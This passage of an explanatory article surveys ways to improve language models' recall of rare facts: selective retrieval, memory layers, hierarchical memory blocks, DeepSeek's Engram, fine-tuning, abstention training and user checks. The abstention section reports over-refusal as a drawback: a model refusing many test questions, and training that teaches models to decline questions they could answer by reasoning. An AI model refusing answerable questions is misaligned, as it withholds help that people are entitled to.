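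Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects and sometimes hurt with popular ones, so the researchers tried retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of relation, such as a film's director, to maximise accuracy on a development set. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method applied to every question. It combined the retriever Contriever with a step in which GPT-3 writes its own background passage before answering. Selective retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half.

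These models are now old, and a newer one would need different thresholds. Smaller models in the study gained little from selective retrieval because their memory was rarely more reliable than the retrieved text.

The rule also has a weakness that better models won't remove. It is based on the subject's popularity, and a popular subject can have obscure facts. Trinity College, Oxford, gets many page views, so a system with this rule might skip the search and name the wrong sister college. Many current assistants decide for themselves when to search, and they will make the same mistake if they decide by how familiar a name is.

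### Memory layers

Facts can also go into extra weights that the model consults only when it needs them. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a transformer's feed-forward layers with *memory layers*. Like a feed-forward layer, a memory layer holds keys and values, but it has millions of pairs and uses only the few whose keys best match the current vector *q*:

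$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i\, v_i .$$

The weights *s<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1 and are larger for better matches.

Comparing *q* with a million keys for every token would be slow, so the layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys each. Pairing every half-key in one list with every half-key in the other gives 1,048,576 full keys. The layer splits *q* in two, finds the best matches for each half in its list, and then compares only the combinations of those matches. This takes about 2,000 short comparisons instead of a million long ones.

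Adding memory parameters raised a 373-million-parameter model's score on TriviaQA from 17.7 to 28.1. A mixture-of-experts model with the same base and more parameters in total reached only 19.9. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with 128 billion memory parameters came close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ten times as much computation. It needed much more storage, however, because it had about 18 times as many parameters in total as the Llama model. TriviaQA also has many questions on well-known subjects, so these gains are weak evidence of better recall of obscure facts.

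### Separate storage for each topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tested rare facts more directly in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by content into four levels of groups, starting with 16 and splitting each group into 16 at the next level, for 65,536 groups at the finest level. Groups can have their own block of weights. For each question, software finds the closest group at each level, loads the matching blocks and adds them to the model's feed-forward layers as extra key-value pairs. A 160-million-parameter model loaded about 18 million extra weights at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion.

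This should reduce forgetting as well as add capacity. Each block trains only on documents from its own group, so text about football can't overwrite a block about chemistry. On tests of specific knowledge, the model scored 40.3% with the blocks chosen for each question and 35.7% with an equally large block trained on all subjects, so most of the gain came from choosing the right blocks. Scores on common-knowledge tests rose by less than one point.

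The most striking result is on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appeared least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time without the memory and 83% with it. That fifth has only about 24 elements, so the model went from roughly 4 right answers to 20. The version with memory had also trained on twice as much text, although extra text alone hardly helped a 410-million-parameter model on the specific-knowledge tests. Even the least-mentioned element appears in every periodic table, so it is a much easier case than a minor bridge.

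The model depends on loading the right block. With the best-matching sixteenth of the bank unavailable, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. On average, though, the model did no worse with a wrong block than with no memory.

Pouransari and colleagues also compared the blocks with retrieval. The table shows the 410-million-parameter model's scores on specific knowledge.

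| Set-up | Score | Size of the store |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 38.5 | – |
| Retrieval from the training documents | 38.1 | 70 terabytes |
| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 41.6 | 21 gigabytes |
| Memory blocks | 44.5 | 25 gigabytes |
| Memory blocks and Wikipedia | 45.7 | about 46 gigabytes |

This comparison probably understates what retrieval can do, because the base model was not trained to answer from supplied documents and the retriever was simple. The memory blocks are about 2,800 times smaller than their source text, so they too are a lossy compression, and nobody can read them to check an answer.

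### DeepSeek's lookup tables

DeepSeek's version, Engram, looks up short sequences of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary transformer wastes several early layers on working out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, and uses hash functions to turn each sequence into row numbers in large tables. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length. The model then multiplies the retrieved content by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the content doesn't fit the context.

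Cheng and colleagues trained two 26.7-billion-parameter models on the same text, with the same computation per token. One had only experts, while in the other, 5.7 billion Engram parameters replaced some of the experts. A third, larger model had 18.5 billion Engram parameters.

| | Experts only | Engram, same total size | Engram, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
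| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Compared with a model of equal size, Engram improved reasoning far more than recall, and it made almost no difference on PopQA. An obscure name often takes more than three tokens, so no single lookup covers it. The rows for that name also change only when its tokens appear in training, which is rare.

When the researchers switched off Engram in a trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading tests. They conclude that the model stores facts mainly in Engram. The results don't quite show this, because the rest of the network had learned to rely on Engram's tables, possibly just to recognise names. Removing the tables could therefore prevent the model from recalling facts stored elsewhere.

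DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion Engram parameters beside 552 billion others, and its base version scores 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified. If we draw a line through the scores of V4-Flash and V4-Pro against the logarithm of their sizes, it predicts about 40% for 552 billion parameters and 44% for the full 748 billion. So V4.1-Flash scores about as well as we would expect from an ordinary DeepSeek model of its size, although it also trained on more text. Engram's main advantage may be that it is cheap to run. In the earlier study, keeping a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor slowed the model by less than 3%.

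Separate tables might also make facts easier to correct. However, *EngramEdit* (2026) points out that the lookup depends on token sequences, not on facts. Questions about a bridge's year, length or architect all contain the same few tokens of its name. The paper's editing method reportedly updates facts while largely preserving unrelated knowledge.

### Giving rare facts more of the training

Developers can also change the training text instead of the network. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest showing the model each rare fact at least 100 times, in varied wording, so that the model can recall it when asked. For a billion rare facts, each in a 20-token sentence, a hundred versions would come to 2 trillion tokens, or only about 6% of V4-Pro's training text. If each fact takes 20 bits and the model stores 1 bit per parameter, the whole set would fill 20 billion parameters, just over 1% of the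 model.

Repetition alone may not be enough, though, since Gu and colleagues' models didn't learn even often-repeated facts when those facts made up too small a share of the text. The company would also need a reliable list of the facts. If it asked a language model to write the list, the model would fill gaps with guesses, and training would then repeat each guess a hundred times. If the company had a trustworthy database, it could let its model search the database instead of training on the facts.

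Pruning removes some of the training text so that the rest appears more often. Gu and colleagues got a model to learn more biographies by deleting half of them, but the model could no longer learn about the people whose biographies were deleted. They also tried adding compact restatements, which fit more mentions of a fact into the same number of tokens. For example, a biography shortened from 100 tokens to 25 can appear four times in the space of the original.

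Deleting text that adds no facts is safer. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek filtered out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, on the grounds that such text mostly repeats existing information. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't measure how this affected the model's knowledge of rare facts. A filter that judges pages by how well they are written can also remove rare facts, since the only page about a minor bridge may be badly written.

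### Teaching new facts to a finished model

A company might prefer to add missing facts after the main training by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examined the side effects in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They questioned a model repeatedly to find out which questions it could already answer correctly, then fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different shares of new facts.

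The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it got more other questions wrong, roughly in proportion to how many of those facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

One explanation is that such examples teach the model to give answers its weights don't support, and that it then does the same on other questions. Another is that new facts overwrite old ones. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation, since new biographies erased old ones. Both could be true, but they need different fixes. Mixing old facts into the new data gives some protection against overwriting but would do less to stop the model from guessing.

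Guo and Li are more optimistic, arguing that extra fine-tuning on random facts should help because it makes the model devote more of its memory to those facts. But their experiments also taught the models which claims to reject. The two views are compatible if a model gets better on the facts in the fine-tuning set and worse on everything else. Fine-tuning would then suit an assistant that only answers questions about a company's product catalogue, but not a general assistant.

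### Teaching a model to decline

To train a model to abstain, developers need examples of questions it can't answer, and these differ from model to model. A common method is to ask the model each question several times and compare the replies with a reference answer. The developers then fine-tune the model to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right and to say "I don't know" to those it usually got wrong.

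How much is lost depends on the cutoff. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 500, a 60% chance on each of 200, and a 5% chance on each of the other 300.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 610 | 390 | 0 |
| Decline the 300 hardest | 595 | 105 | 300 |
| Decline the 200 uncertain ones too | 475 | 25 | 500 |

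Switching from the first policy to the second loses 15 right answers and avoids 285 wrong ones. Switching from the second to the third loses 120 right answers and avoids 80 wrong ones, which makes sense only if a false answer does more harm than a missing one.

These figures assume that the model perfectly separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. With new questions, it has to rely on internal signals such as how familiar a name is, so it will decline some questions it could have answered and still guess on others. Guo and Li cite three studies that found both problems in models allowed to abstain. Guo and Li's theorem implies that no confidence threshold can remove this trade-off.

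Claude Sonnet 4 refused many questions on Li's test, which may show how large the drawback can be. But Anthropic's training methods aren't public, so we can't say that abstention training caused the refusals.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts that a model can't recall directly. If developers choose training examples by testing the model without reasoning, they will label many of these facts as unknown and teach the model to refuse questions it could have answered by reasoning.

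### Checking an answer yourself

Anyone with a niche question can run a rough version of the semantic entropy test by asking the question again in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model's input includes its first answer, so its second tends to agree. Some assistants also carry notes from one conversation to the next, so it's best to switch that feature off. The question shouldn't contain the suspected answer. "When did the bridge open?" is a better test than "Did the bridge open in 1934?"

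Compare the specifics, such as dates, names, titles and numbers, because general descriptions will agree whether or not the model has stored anything. If three sessions give three different years, the model is almost certainly guessing. ("1998" and "1 October 1998" don't count as a disagreement.)

Agreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence of stored knowledge when a guess could produce many different answers. The table covers the case where the model has stored nothing and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

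| What the model would guess from | Chance that three answers agree |
|---|---|
| 40 equally likely years | 0.06% |
| 4 equally likely decades | 6% |
| Two languages, one with 90% probability | 73% |

If three answers give the same year, that is good evidence that something in the weights favours that year, but three answers that name the same language prove very little. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answers will match every time, whether or not the weights store the fact.

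An answer can be false even when there is good evidence that the weights favour it. The model may have learned a common error, or it may be giving a better-known fact instead of the right one, as with the two novels called *Choke*. Adding a distinguishing detail to the question, such as the year of publication, doesn't always help.

A model from another company gives a better second opinion because, as Li found, unrelated models seldom invent the same specific answer. But models trained on the same mistaken web pages can repeat the same error, and if both models search, they may also use the same page.

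The most reliable check is to ask for a source and open it. A model without search produces the reference from memory, so both the title and the fact may be invented. With search, the link usually works, but the page may not support the claim. The reader can check that the page contains the exact detail and is about the right person or thing, since obscure people often share a name with someone better known. If two pages give the same year in the same words, one has probably copied the other, and they count as a single source.
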